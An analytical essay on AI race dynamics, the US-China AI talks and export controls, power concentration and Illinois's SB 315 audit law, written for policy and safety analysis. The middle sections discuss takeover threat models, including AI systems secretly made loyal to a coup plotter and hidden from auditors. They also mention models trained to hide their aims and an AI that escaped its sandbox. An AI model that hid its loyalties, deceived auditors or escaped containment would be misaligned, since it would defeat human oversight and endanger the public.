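They also conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The invented figures above can produce either dilemma. The table adds the assumption that the home country has a 90 percent chance of leading if it races alone.

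| | Risk if hurrying adds 5 points | Risk if hurrying adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 15% | 15% |
| Only the home country races | 15.5% | 13.7% |
| Both race | 18% | 16% |
| Only the rival races | 20.5% | 19.1% |

With 5 points, the home country should race only if the rival does. If the rival sees things the same way, the two countries face a trust dilemma. With 3 points, the home country should race whatever the rival does, and both countries end up worse off than if both had held back. Whether trust would be enough to prevent a race therefore depends on how dangerous it is to rush, and the American and Chinese governments may disagree about that.

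Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong against people who share its assumptions. Someone who expects AI to bring economic growth but no decisive military advantage can reject those assumptions, though losing the race would then matter much less. A harder problem is that even in a trust dilemma, a government that expects its rival to race should race too. Each side needs evidence about the other, which racing tends to destroy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, warns that racing promotes secrecy, which makes public debate about the dangers harder. Secrecy would also make it harder for a country that was holding back to prove it.

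*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. This could happen in a trust dilemma, or in a prisoner's dilemma if the countries can punish cheating.

### Leads, enmity and information

The best-known model of an AI race is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that developers in this model have an incentive to cut safety to improve their chance of winning, which encourages their competitors to do the same.

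Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1, the probability that its system causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if another team wins safely. The number $e$ is the enmity between the teams, from 0 if they don't mind who wins to 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

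Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team is ahead of the next by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake it by accepting a safety level just below $s-\Delta$. It would then get about $s-\Delta$ instead of $(1-e)s$, so it has no reason to overtake as long as $s$ is at most $\Delta/e$. The leader therefore chooses

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

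With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 40 percent. With an enmity of 1, it is 20 percent.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams, more enmity and, to their surprise, more information can increase the danger. The table shows the chance of disaster at maximum enmity, with each team's capability equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
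|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Information lets a team with a big lead take more care, but closely matched teams learn from it that they need to cut safety drastically. On average, the second effect is larger here.

Applied to states, the formula supports arguments both for and against chip export controls. A larger American lead would leave room for more safety, as supporters of the controls hope. But the controls could also increase enmity, which lowers safety. If they raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.24 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.65, safety would fall from 40 to 37 percent.

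In the model, each team chooses only once, so it excludes threats, promises and gradual trust. A later model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, has two firms choose how fast to advance while both face the same danger of disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to maintain a slower pace, so information helps in this model. The difference probably arises because a firm can respond to a competitor speeding up only if it can see that happening. Two states might therefore be safer not knowing exactly how close they are unless they have an agreement, in which case they need to know.

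In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more at first, but it exposed the person who chose it to a growing risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Unsafe choices depended not only on attitudes to risk but also on early habits, what the opponent did and fear of falling behind. This makes it more plausible that one side's haste causes some of the other's. But participants who chose unsafe development put only themselves at risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit both countries. Governments also have advisers, intelligence services and months to decide.

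### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the fullest cases for American leadership in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Like the people Katzke and Futerman argue against, he expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and he fears that a dictatorship with that advantage could last indefinitely. He also argues that a comfortable lead would give a country time to make its systems safe at the most dangerous stage, and that a lead of only two months would be too short for this. He therefore wants American laboratories to guard their secrets much better, since a stolen model would wipe out the lead. He wants the United States to secure its lead and then offer China a share of the benefits in return for limits on dangerous development.

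In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei expected that building AI better than people at almost everything would take millions of chips. He argued that if export controls kept China from getting that many, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least temporarily, and they might make the advantage last by using AI to build better AI.

This case is stronger than the first row of the example suggests, because a country can lead without hurrying. Suppose better security and export controls gave the United States a 90 percent chance of leading without hurrying, while China hurried anyway. The risk would be $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 25$, or 11.5 percent, which is lower than the 15 percent under an agreement with even chances. This approach also avoids the risk that a rival cheats on an agreement. Anyone who argues for restraint has to answer this version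 of the case.

It relies on the leader using its lead for safety, but the evidence for that is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted short delays. But in September President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report of a speech by the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. A government that sees every safeguard as a threat to its lead won't use that lead for safety. And if several American companies are within a month of each other, no one company can slow down by eight months without falling behind the others, even if they all lead China by that much.

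Measuring the effect of export controls also requires a baseline. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Trump acknowledged in November that China will develop its own chips if the United States refuses to supply them. If a refusal kept a million chips out of China but led Chinese factories to make 300,000 more, the controls would reduce China's supply by 700,000. Over a longer period, the extra Chinese production might grow enough to cancel that reduction.

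Bessent gives a different reason for keeping the lead. He considers it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Better models can help defenders find flaws before attackers do, but defenders need access to those models, and a company racing to train the next one may not provide it.

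Some people who make this argument have a financial interest in it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against safety regulation, for example, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. These financial interests are a reason to ask for evidence about what China is doing, though they don't refute Aschenbrenner.

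### Whether China is racing

In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts a Chinese strategy of long-term development with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

If he is right, racing looks much worse. Suppose China isn't hurrying. If the United States takes its time, it has an 80 percent chance of leading, and the risk is 12 percent. If it races, those figures rise to 90 percent and 15.5 percent. Racing then adds 3.5 percentage points of risk and protects against very little. It might also frighten China into a race it hadn't planned.

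However, a government's priorities aren't the same as its companies' aims. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long said that general intelligence is his goal. A company with such an aim could reach the frontier without a national plan, though it would probably need a great many chips. The government could also change its priorities once it thought superintelligence was close.

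More recently, Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected calls by Amodei and Sam Altman to slow AI development. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that they were responding to essays the two executives published on 30 November. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that development matters more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University thinks that AI has already begun to improve itself, but he too opposes slowing down. All three favour working with the United States on safety.

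These advisers and academics may not speak for the government, and rejecting a request from American executives is easier than ignoring an actual American pause. Still, their comments make it seem less likely that China would slow down just because the United States did, though they don't show that it would speed up. A third possibility is that China would continue at its usual pace, with inspections.

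Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead in AI capability but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he sees this as an obstacle to cooperation. Bessent said in November that China's own chip industry was "probably many years behind", and that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may buy under licence. He has a stake in saying that export controls work. His assessment and McGuire's could both be true, because developers can make up for weaker chips with better methods or by renting computing power abroad. The US Commerce Department restricted such renting on 16 November.

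### The bomb that Germany didn't build

In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The same fear later drew many scientists into the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one first. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. Allied investigators learned how little Germany had achieved from documents they captured in Strasbourg in November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945.

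In 1942 the Allies couldn't rule out Hitler having the only atomic bomb, and even a small chance of that was a serious reason to act. Their mistake about Germany therefore doesn't prove that starting the project was wrong. The project's later history is more troubling for advocates of an AI race. By the end of 1944 its original reason had gone, but it already had money, staff and other purposes. It also helped a different rival, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 more likely, so governments can also underestimate a rival.

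The comparison between wartime Germany and China today holds better for intentions than for capability. Germany's work was secret, whereas outsiders can test the AI models that Chinese companies release, and China clearly has a serious AI industry. But Americans could overestimate how badly the Chinese government wants superintelligence and how much safety it would give up to get it first. Acting on such a mistake could also do more harm today, because rushing the Manhattan Project mostly didn't endanger the American public, while rushing to build superintelligence could endanger everyone.

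### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Earlier talks on AI mostly went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese officials at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

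The Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the first round of new talks in September, as 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports. Later that month, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, but the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

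*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three aims for the next round of the dialogue: a common way to grade AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a wider international framework. Bessent wanted to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping humans in charge. Neither list includes a limit on the pace of development. The dialogue therefore doesn't put the two countries in the fourth row of the example, and an American official choosing a policy in December 2026 should not use that row as the baseline.

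Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed never to launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

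The incident channel could still reduce the risk of war. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that it wasn't attacking. Suppose such misunderstandings add one percentage point to the risk while both countries race, and the channel prevents half of them. It would then lower the risk by half a point, compared with the 3 points from an agreement to hold back. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

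Even the channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree which incidents to pass on. The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Trump has since said he expects to meet Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

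## Comparing who would end up in control

The calculations about racing covered only catastrophe. A dictator using AI to rule the world forever would not count as a catastrophe in them, because a human would still be in control, but many people would think that future almost as bad. To judge it, we need to rate how well the future goes as well as estimate the probability of disaster.

Suppose we score futures from 0 for extinction to 100 for the best future we could hope for. A government is considering merging its country's frontier developers into a single national project, and the future would score 50 on average if it did. All the scores are invented.

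| Who has control without the national project | Score | Effect of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Many people and institutions, as today | 80 | −30 |
| Several developers that balance one another | 60 | −10 |
| A rival state | 35 | +15 |
| A small group at home | 20 | +30 |
| No human | 15 | +35 |

The project looks terrible compared with today's spread of power and excellent compared with a takeover by AI. Suppose that without the project, either several developers would balance one another or a rival state would end up in control. The project then improves the average outcome only if the chance of the rival state ending up in control is above 40 percent. Two people can therefore agree on every score in the table and still disagree about the project, because they expect different things to happen without it.

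### How a few people could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) studies how control could pass to a small group, or even to one person. Today even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI that outperformed the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and political strategy could make all these people unnecessary. If each copy needed about as much computing power as a human brain, the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies by 2030.

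A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. He is often already the formal head of the armed forces, so he would have a respectable reason to ask for military robots that put his orders first. The chief executive of an AI company could tell the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass that loyalty on to the next until the army bought a model that had it. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to hack military robots, build weapons in factories without human workers, or win elections and then dismantle the checks on their power.

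These methods reinforce one another, since people with exclusive access to the best AI can hide secret loyalties from auditors who have weaker tools. The plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

All of this requires AI far beyond what existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote. Researchers had already trained models to hide their aims, but only in basic ways that were easy to discover. Davidson and colleagues also don't claim how many people would try to seize power. They describe how a coup could happen, which is enough to justify precautions but not to estimate a probability.

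Davidson and colleagues consider a coup worse than a state that still depends on its people. They call it "wholly illegitimate" and add that the new ruler could commit atrocities, stay in power indefinitely and, if he ruled the country with the most advanced AI, perhaps take over the world. The plotter may be comparing the coup with something else. As they note in a footnote, some people might seize power because they believe that not doing so would lead to a global catastrophe. In one of the report's fictional scenarios, Dr. Nathan Reeves, who runs an American government AI project, fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon. He secretly makes the project's AI systems loyal to himself, and his robots surround the White House when the president tries to escalate a conflict.

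Anyone planning a coup can justify it by imagining a bad enough alternative. Davidson and colleagues reply that people who don't know who will be in a position to seize power all have an interest in preventing anyone from seizing it. Instead of comparing their own rule with a rival's, these people would compare rule by whoever seizes power first with no one seizing power.

Davidson also posted a summary on LessWrong, *AI-enabled coups*, which argues that preventing coups is worthwhile even if a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A commenter objected that a coup might end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. Let $a$ be the chance of an AI takeover without a coup, $b$ the chance that remains after one, and $w$ the badness of human takeover relative to AI takeover. The coup does less damage than its absence if

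$$b + (1-b)\,w < a.$$

If $w$ is 0.1 and there is no remaining risk, this holds whenever $a$ is above 10 percent. If $a$ is instead 15 percent, with $w$ still at 0.1, the coup is the lesser evil as long as $b$ is below about 5.6 percent.

The replies on the forum mostly concern $a$ and $b$. Someone who uses AI to stage a coup has to trust it with military force, and he can't have people monitor it, because most of them oppose him. So $b$ could be high, especially if the international race continues. If the AI hands him power, its developers probably succeeded in making it obedient, in which case $a$ was already low. If $a$ is 3 percent in those cases, a coup raises the expected loss from 3 percent to at least 10 percent.

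People almost always make decisions about specific measures, rather than choosing between a coup and no coup. For example, a company can decide whether to have auditors search its models for hidden loyalties. The same search might also find a model with hidden aims of its own, so it would reduce both risks. Other measures might reduce one risk and increase the other, so each measure needs its own comparison.

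### Takeover by people or by AI

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans tentatively towards the view that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. His comparison assumes that one or the other happens, so it gives no reason to welcome an AI takeover if we could prevent both.

Davidson first compares how people and AI systems get their values. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and daily life still rewards subtler kinds of selfishness. AI companies try to reward their models only for being helpful and kind, and they can watch a model far more closely than parents can watch a child. He therefore expects the average AI system to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does.

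The people or AI systems that seize power would not be typical of their group. Davidson draws a graph in which AI systems have better values than people on average but vary more, because we know less about how they will turn out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that values in both groups follow a bell curve. People average 50 points with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10, AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30, and any person or AI system below 30 seizes power. The people who seize power then average 26 points, and the AI systems that do so average 14.

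Davidson explains that the graph is misleading because whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. An AI might have learned good goals without learning that it mustn't take over the world to achieve them. If an AI did take over, that would be strong evidence that it was disobedient, but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad.

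We can add this to the example by letting $\rho$ be the correlation between having good values and being unwilling to seize power. When $\rho$ is 1, the two always go together, as in the graph, and when it is 0, they are unrelated. If about 2 percent of people and 16 percent of AI systems seize power, as before, the values of those who seize it average roughly $50 - 24\rho$ for the people and $60 - 46\rho$ for the AI systems.

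| Correlation | People who seize power | AI systems that seize power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 45 | 51 |
| 0.45 | 39 | 39 |
| 0.8 | 31 | 23 |
| 1 | 26 | 14 |

If the correlation is the same for people and AI systems, AI takeover is better below about 0.45 and human takeover is better above it. Davidson suspects that the correlation differs between the two. He expects a person who takes over the world to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous, which suggests a high correlation for people. With a correlation of 0.8 for people and 0.2 for AI systems, AI takeover scores 51 and human takeover scores 31, so AI takeover is better.

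A human ruler might torture people out of sadism or revenge, which an AI with strange goals would have no reason to do. But many dictators are cruel because they need to hold on to power, and one with unlimited wealth and a loyal robot army would have less need to be cruel. Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence, because a superintelligent ruler would make fewer disastrous mistakes. He acknowledges that this advantage disappears if the human ruler takes advice from equally good AI. Someone who used AI to take over the world would presumably have access to such advice.

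The argument is weakest where it extrapolates from polite chatbots. Davidson points out that companies will increasingly train models on automated tasks that reward steady progress and avoiding anything the task doesn't need. An AI with those drives might fill the future with things of little value to people, though he expects that some kindness would survive. The OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox in 2026 shows that obedience can fail even when a company tries hard to instil it, but it is much weaker evidence about what such a system would do if it controlled the world.

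In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one critic noted that AI systems often learn goals their trainers didn't intend, such as spotting rulers in medical images instead of tumours. Another commenter replied that the example showed that AI can fail to learn what we want, but not that its goals would be incomprehensible to us. The critic accepted the distinction but still expected more complex systems to have stranger goals, and admitted this was an intuition. Someone else cited an experiment in which GPT-3.5, an old model, cooperated about 65 percent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37 percent for people, although the model had nothing to gain or lose.

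The same critic argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human takeover to end in human extinction, since almost no competent person wants everyone dead. His opponent replied that conquerors have always needed other people, but one with AI could replace them all. The critic answered that a tyranny can end as long as people are alive, while extinction is permanent. That is a good reason to consider extinction worse than tyranny, but it is weaker if AI lets a tyrant rule forever, as Davidson and colleagues fear.

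Suppose someone is deciding whether to work on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Extra work matters most where alignment would otherwise narrowly fail, and an AI that narrowly missed alignment has probably kept some human values. The right comparison for this person is therefore with an AI takeover that is better than average.

### One Western project or several

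*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) applies similar worries to a decision governments could face. Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies AI strategy. They compare merging all Western development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project with leaving it to several. Their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, but they are very unsure.

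A merger would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. How much this helps depends on what would have happened otherwise. The benefit is smaller if governments could have regulated the companies, or if competition leads them to publish safety research and expose one another's mistakes.

How a merger of Western AI developers affects China's position depends heavily on how China reacts. In this invented example, pooling computing chips saves the West six months, and the merger makes each attempt to steal the West's best model less likely to succeed. If China reacts, it merges its own developers and increases its theft attempts from 10 to 20.

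| | Several projects | One project, no Chinese reaction | One project, China reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the West has superhuman AI | 36 months | 30 months | 30 months |
| Time until China has it | 44 months | 44 months | 36 months |
| Western lead | 8 months | 14 months | 6 months |
| Chance that one theft attempt succeeds | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Chance that China steals the model | 40% | 26% | 46% |

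The merger lengthens the Western lead and protects the model better if China doesn't react, but shortens the lead and protects the model less well if it does. Even without a reaction, the merger may not save six months, because Forethought expects a single project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive. China might also try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if the government had justified the merger to the public as a way to beat China, it might find it politically difficult to use a longer lead for a pause.

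Terrorists and other thieves would be less likely than China to double their efforts, so Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep dangerous models away from them than from China.

A merger would concentrate power whatever China did. It would leave no competing company with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. The merged project would have less reason to sell its best models cheaply to everyone else, and it would work closely with a single government. Officials could try to imitate a market, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. But a later government could reverse that policy, whereas a competitor has its own reasons to keep competing. Forethought essentially argues that this harm is fairly certain, while most of the benefits of a merger depend on a rival doing nothing.

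Forethought lists several ways it could be wrong. China may lack the chips to speed up, protecting several projects well enough may be impossible, and regulation may fail to slow the race between companies. Some critics think a central project would slow AI down a lot, which would be a reason to favour such a project for anyone who wants more time. More projects also mean more chances of a disaster. If five projects each had an independent 4 percent chance of building an AI that takes over, the combined chance would be about 18 percent, compared with 4 percent for one project. The real difference would be smaller, because the projects would use similar methods and tend to fail together.

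Training costs could also drive most developers out of business, in which case a merger today should be compared with having one or two companies a few years from now. Forethought doubts that only one would remain, because a second company can make a profit if the revenues are more than double the cost of training. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines another option, a collaboration between governments. Forethought describes the papers in this series as closer to work in progress than its usual publications, and doesn't plan to pursue most of the research further. A collaboration belongs in the comparison only if other governments would join it. If they would, a purely Western project is no longer justified just by being better than several companies.

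### One side at its best, the other at its worst

Forethought concludes that the difference between a good and a bad single project is larger than the difference between one project and several. People can therefore easily choose examples that suit their conclusion. An advocate of a merger can compare an accountable national project with badly regulated companies, while an opponent can compare a lawless project with well-regulated companies.

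The same thing happens when people compare their own country with a rival. Suppose the scores of 50 for the national project and 35 for the rival state are each a weighted average of two outcomes. The national project has a 60 percent chance of staying accountable, which scores 70, and a 40 percent chance of coming under a small group's control, which scores 20. The rival is equally likely to rule tolerably, which scores 60, or brutally, which scores 10.

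| Comparison | National project | Rival state | Advantage of the national project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best with worst | 70 | 10 | +60 |
| Average with average | 50 | 35 | +15 |
| Worst with best | 20 | 60 | −40 |

Someone who compares the accountable project with the brutal rival overstates the advantage by a factor of four, and might accept almost any harm or risk to win. Suppose the country has to automate its army quickly to win, and this raises the chance that a small group seizes control from 40 to 70 percent. The project's average then falls to 35, so the country gains nothing by beating the rival. Someone comparing only the best case with the worst would never notice this, because that comparison leaves out how rushing affects the home country.

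It is fair to give the two sides different odds of a good outcome if evidence supports the difference. Independent courts and a free press, for example, are good reasons to expect less abuse. But it is a mistake to treat a good outcome as certain for one side and impossible for the other.

Fear of a coup can lead to the same mistake. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* worried that leaders who believed in the danger would put their own allies in charge of the AI laboratories. Those leaders would be comparing trustworthy friends with ruthless enemies. Another commenter pointed out that only one small group can win, that it probably won't be yours, and that allies can turn on each other. People make much the same comparison about humanity as a whole when they assume that human control of AI would go well and compare it with control by a hostile AI.

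### Institutions that would not last

Today's spread of power scored 80 in the first table, but AI could weaken it without a coup. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, the description of a podcast interview with Davidson, says that democracies could flourish after the Industrial Revolution because nations needed educated and empowered citizens to stay competitive. Advanced AI might end that need. Davidson and colleagues compare the danger to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals instead of taxes on their people become less accountable to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could also become less accountable.

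In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, David Duvenaud discusses how people could gradually lose their economic and political influence, and even their property rights could erode. This could leave no human in control, the outcome in the last row of the first table, without anyone seizing power.

So a score of 80 is right only if today's institutions stay as they are. Suppose instead that they have an even chance of surviving the automation of most work, and that the future scores 30 if they don't survive. The average is then 55, and the national project, at 50, is worse by 5 points instead of 30.

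Supporters of concentrated power could abuse this reasoning by claiming that democracy is doomed whatever anyone does. To guard against that, we can ask what each institution depends on and which courses of action would remove it. For example, soldiers can check a president by refusing illegal orders, but only while the army uses human soldiers. If the army would replace them with robots whether or not the project went ahead, both sides of the comparison should leave out that check. If the army would replace them only because of the project, the loss of the check is one of the project's effects, and leaving the soldiers out of the baseline would hide it. A legislature could also prevent some of the erosion of these checks, and so improve the baseline, by requiring several suppliers for military AI and forbidding any one person to command most of it.

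### Agreeing on the baseline and still disagreeing

A baseline determines what we compare, but it can't tell us which outcome is better. Suppose everyone agrees that a merger would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10 to 5 percent, but raise the chance of a permanent human dictatorship from 5 to 15 percent. If a dictatorship is $w$ times as bad as an AI takeover, the merger is an improvement when

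$$5 + 15w < 10 + 5w,$$

which means when $w$ is below one half. Someone who thinks a dictatorship is a tenth as bad, because people would survive it and might overthrow it, should support the merger. Someone who shares Davidson's tentative view that human takeover is worse puts $w$ above 1 and should oppose it. Neither has made a mistake about the baseline, and better forecasts of China's behaviour wouldn't settle the argument unless they changed the probabilities. Forethought says that it hasn't modelled this trade-off. It puts the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which also makes it readier than many others to give priority to preventing dictatorship.

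The scores also depend on whose lives are counted. Another commenter on the coup report observed that if one country's government controls superintelligence, everybody outside that country is unrepresented even without a coup. The difference between an elected American government and an American dictator may seem enormous to an American but smaller to a Nigerian, who has no vote either way. The Nigerian may care more about whether any country should have that much power over the rest.

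## Comparing with other rules for AI

Some of what a new AI rule requires would usually happen without it. Other governments may already demand much of the same thing, companies may do part of it voluntarily, or a national law may soon replace the rule. A strict rule can therefore have less effect than a mild one introduced where nothing else is in place.

### What Illinois requires

The answer can vary greatly for a single law, such as Illinois's SB 315. The state's Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose safety duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and says it goes further than either by requiring a yearly independent audit.

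The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places its main duties on companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. From January 2028, they must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If it breaks these rules, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

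Auditors check whether each company complies with the framework it wrote for itself, so a company with a weak framework can still pass. The audits should therefore help mainly by catching companies that break their own rules. Any estimate that assumes auditors will also make those rules stricter needs a further argument.

The law also sets a baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives it too, which prevents the ratchet that post-AI baselines allow. The baseline can still move, because anyone can post a chatbot's answer on a public website.

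### What the audits add

Suppose we count the serious safety failures that large developers leave uncorrected in 2028. All the figures are invented.

| Other rules and audits in 2028 | Failures without SB 315 | Failures with SB 315 | Effect of SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 22 | −18 |
| Duties in California, New York and the EU | 30 | 21 | −9 |
| The same duties, plus voluntary audits | 24 | 20 | −4 |
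| Federal law with weaker audits, stricter state laws survive | 23 | 20 | −3 |
| Federal law with weaker audits, state laws overridden | 23 | 23 | 0 |

The 18 would be the right figure if Illinois had acted first and alone. It can be used to judge whether a law like this is better than nothing, which is a reasonable question, but nobody in Illinois faced that choice in 2026.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *United States*). New York's takes effect in January 2027. Illinois borrowed many of its core duties from these two laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that the two laws and the relevant parts of the EU's AI Act mostly require developers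 to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them, while Illinois also requires outside verification. Neither California nor New York has a matching audit duty, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

Compared with these existing duties, SB 315 adds little besides the audits. The audits also overlap a little with European practice, because companies that sign the EU's voluntary code for the most capable models are expected to use independent evaluators in many cases. Testing a model is different from auditing a company's compliance, but both would uncover some of the same failures.

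Costs need the same baseline as benefits. If a developer spends $10 million a year on compliance and would spend $7 million anyway because of other laws, SB 315 costs the company $3 million. An opponent who attributes the whole $10 million to SB 315 makes the same mistake as a supporter who credits the bill with safety frameworks that California already requires.

### Audits that companies have promised

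On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments, including internal controls on models, a team to check that the controls work, and outside audits. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and would "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

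If all six companies kept this promise indefinitely and chose auditors as independent and thorough as Illinois requires, SB 315 would add only publication and penalties in their case. It could add more for companies that didn't sign the accord, such as Amazon and Microsoft, which have published safety frameworks.

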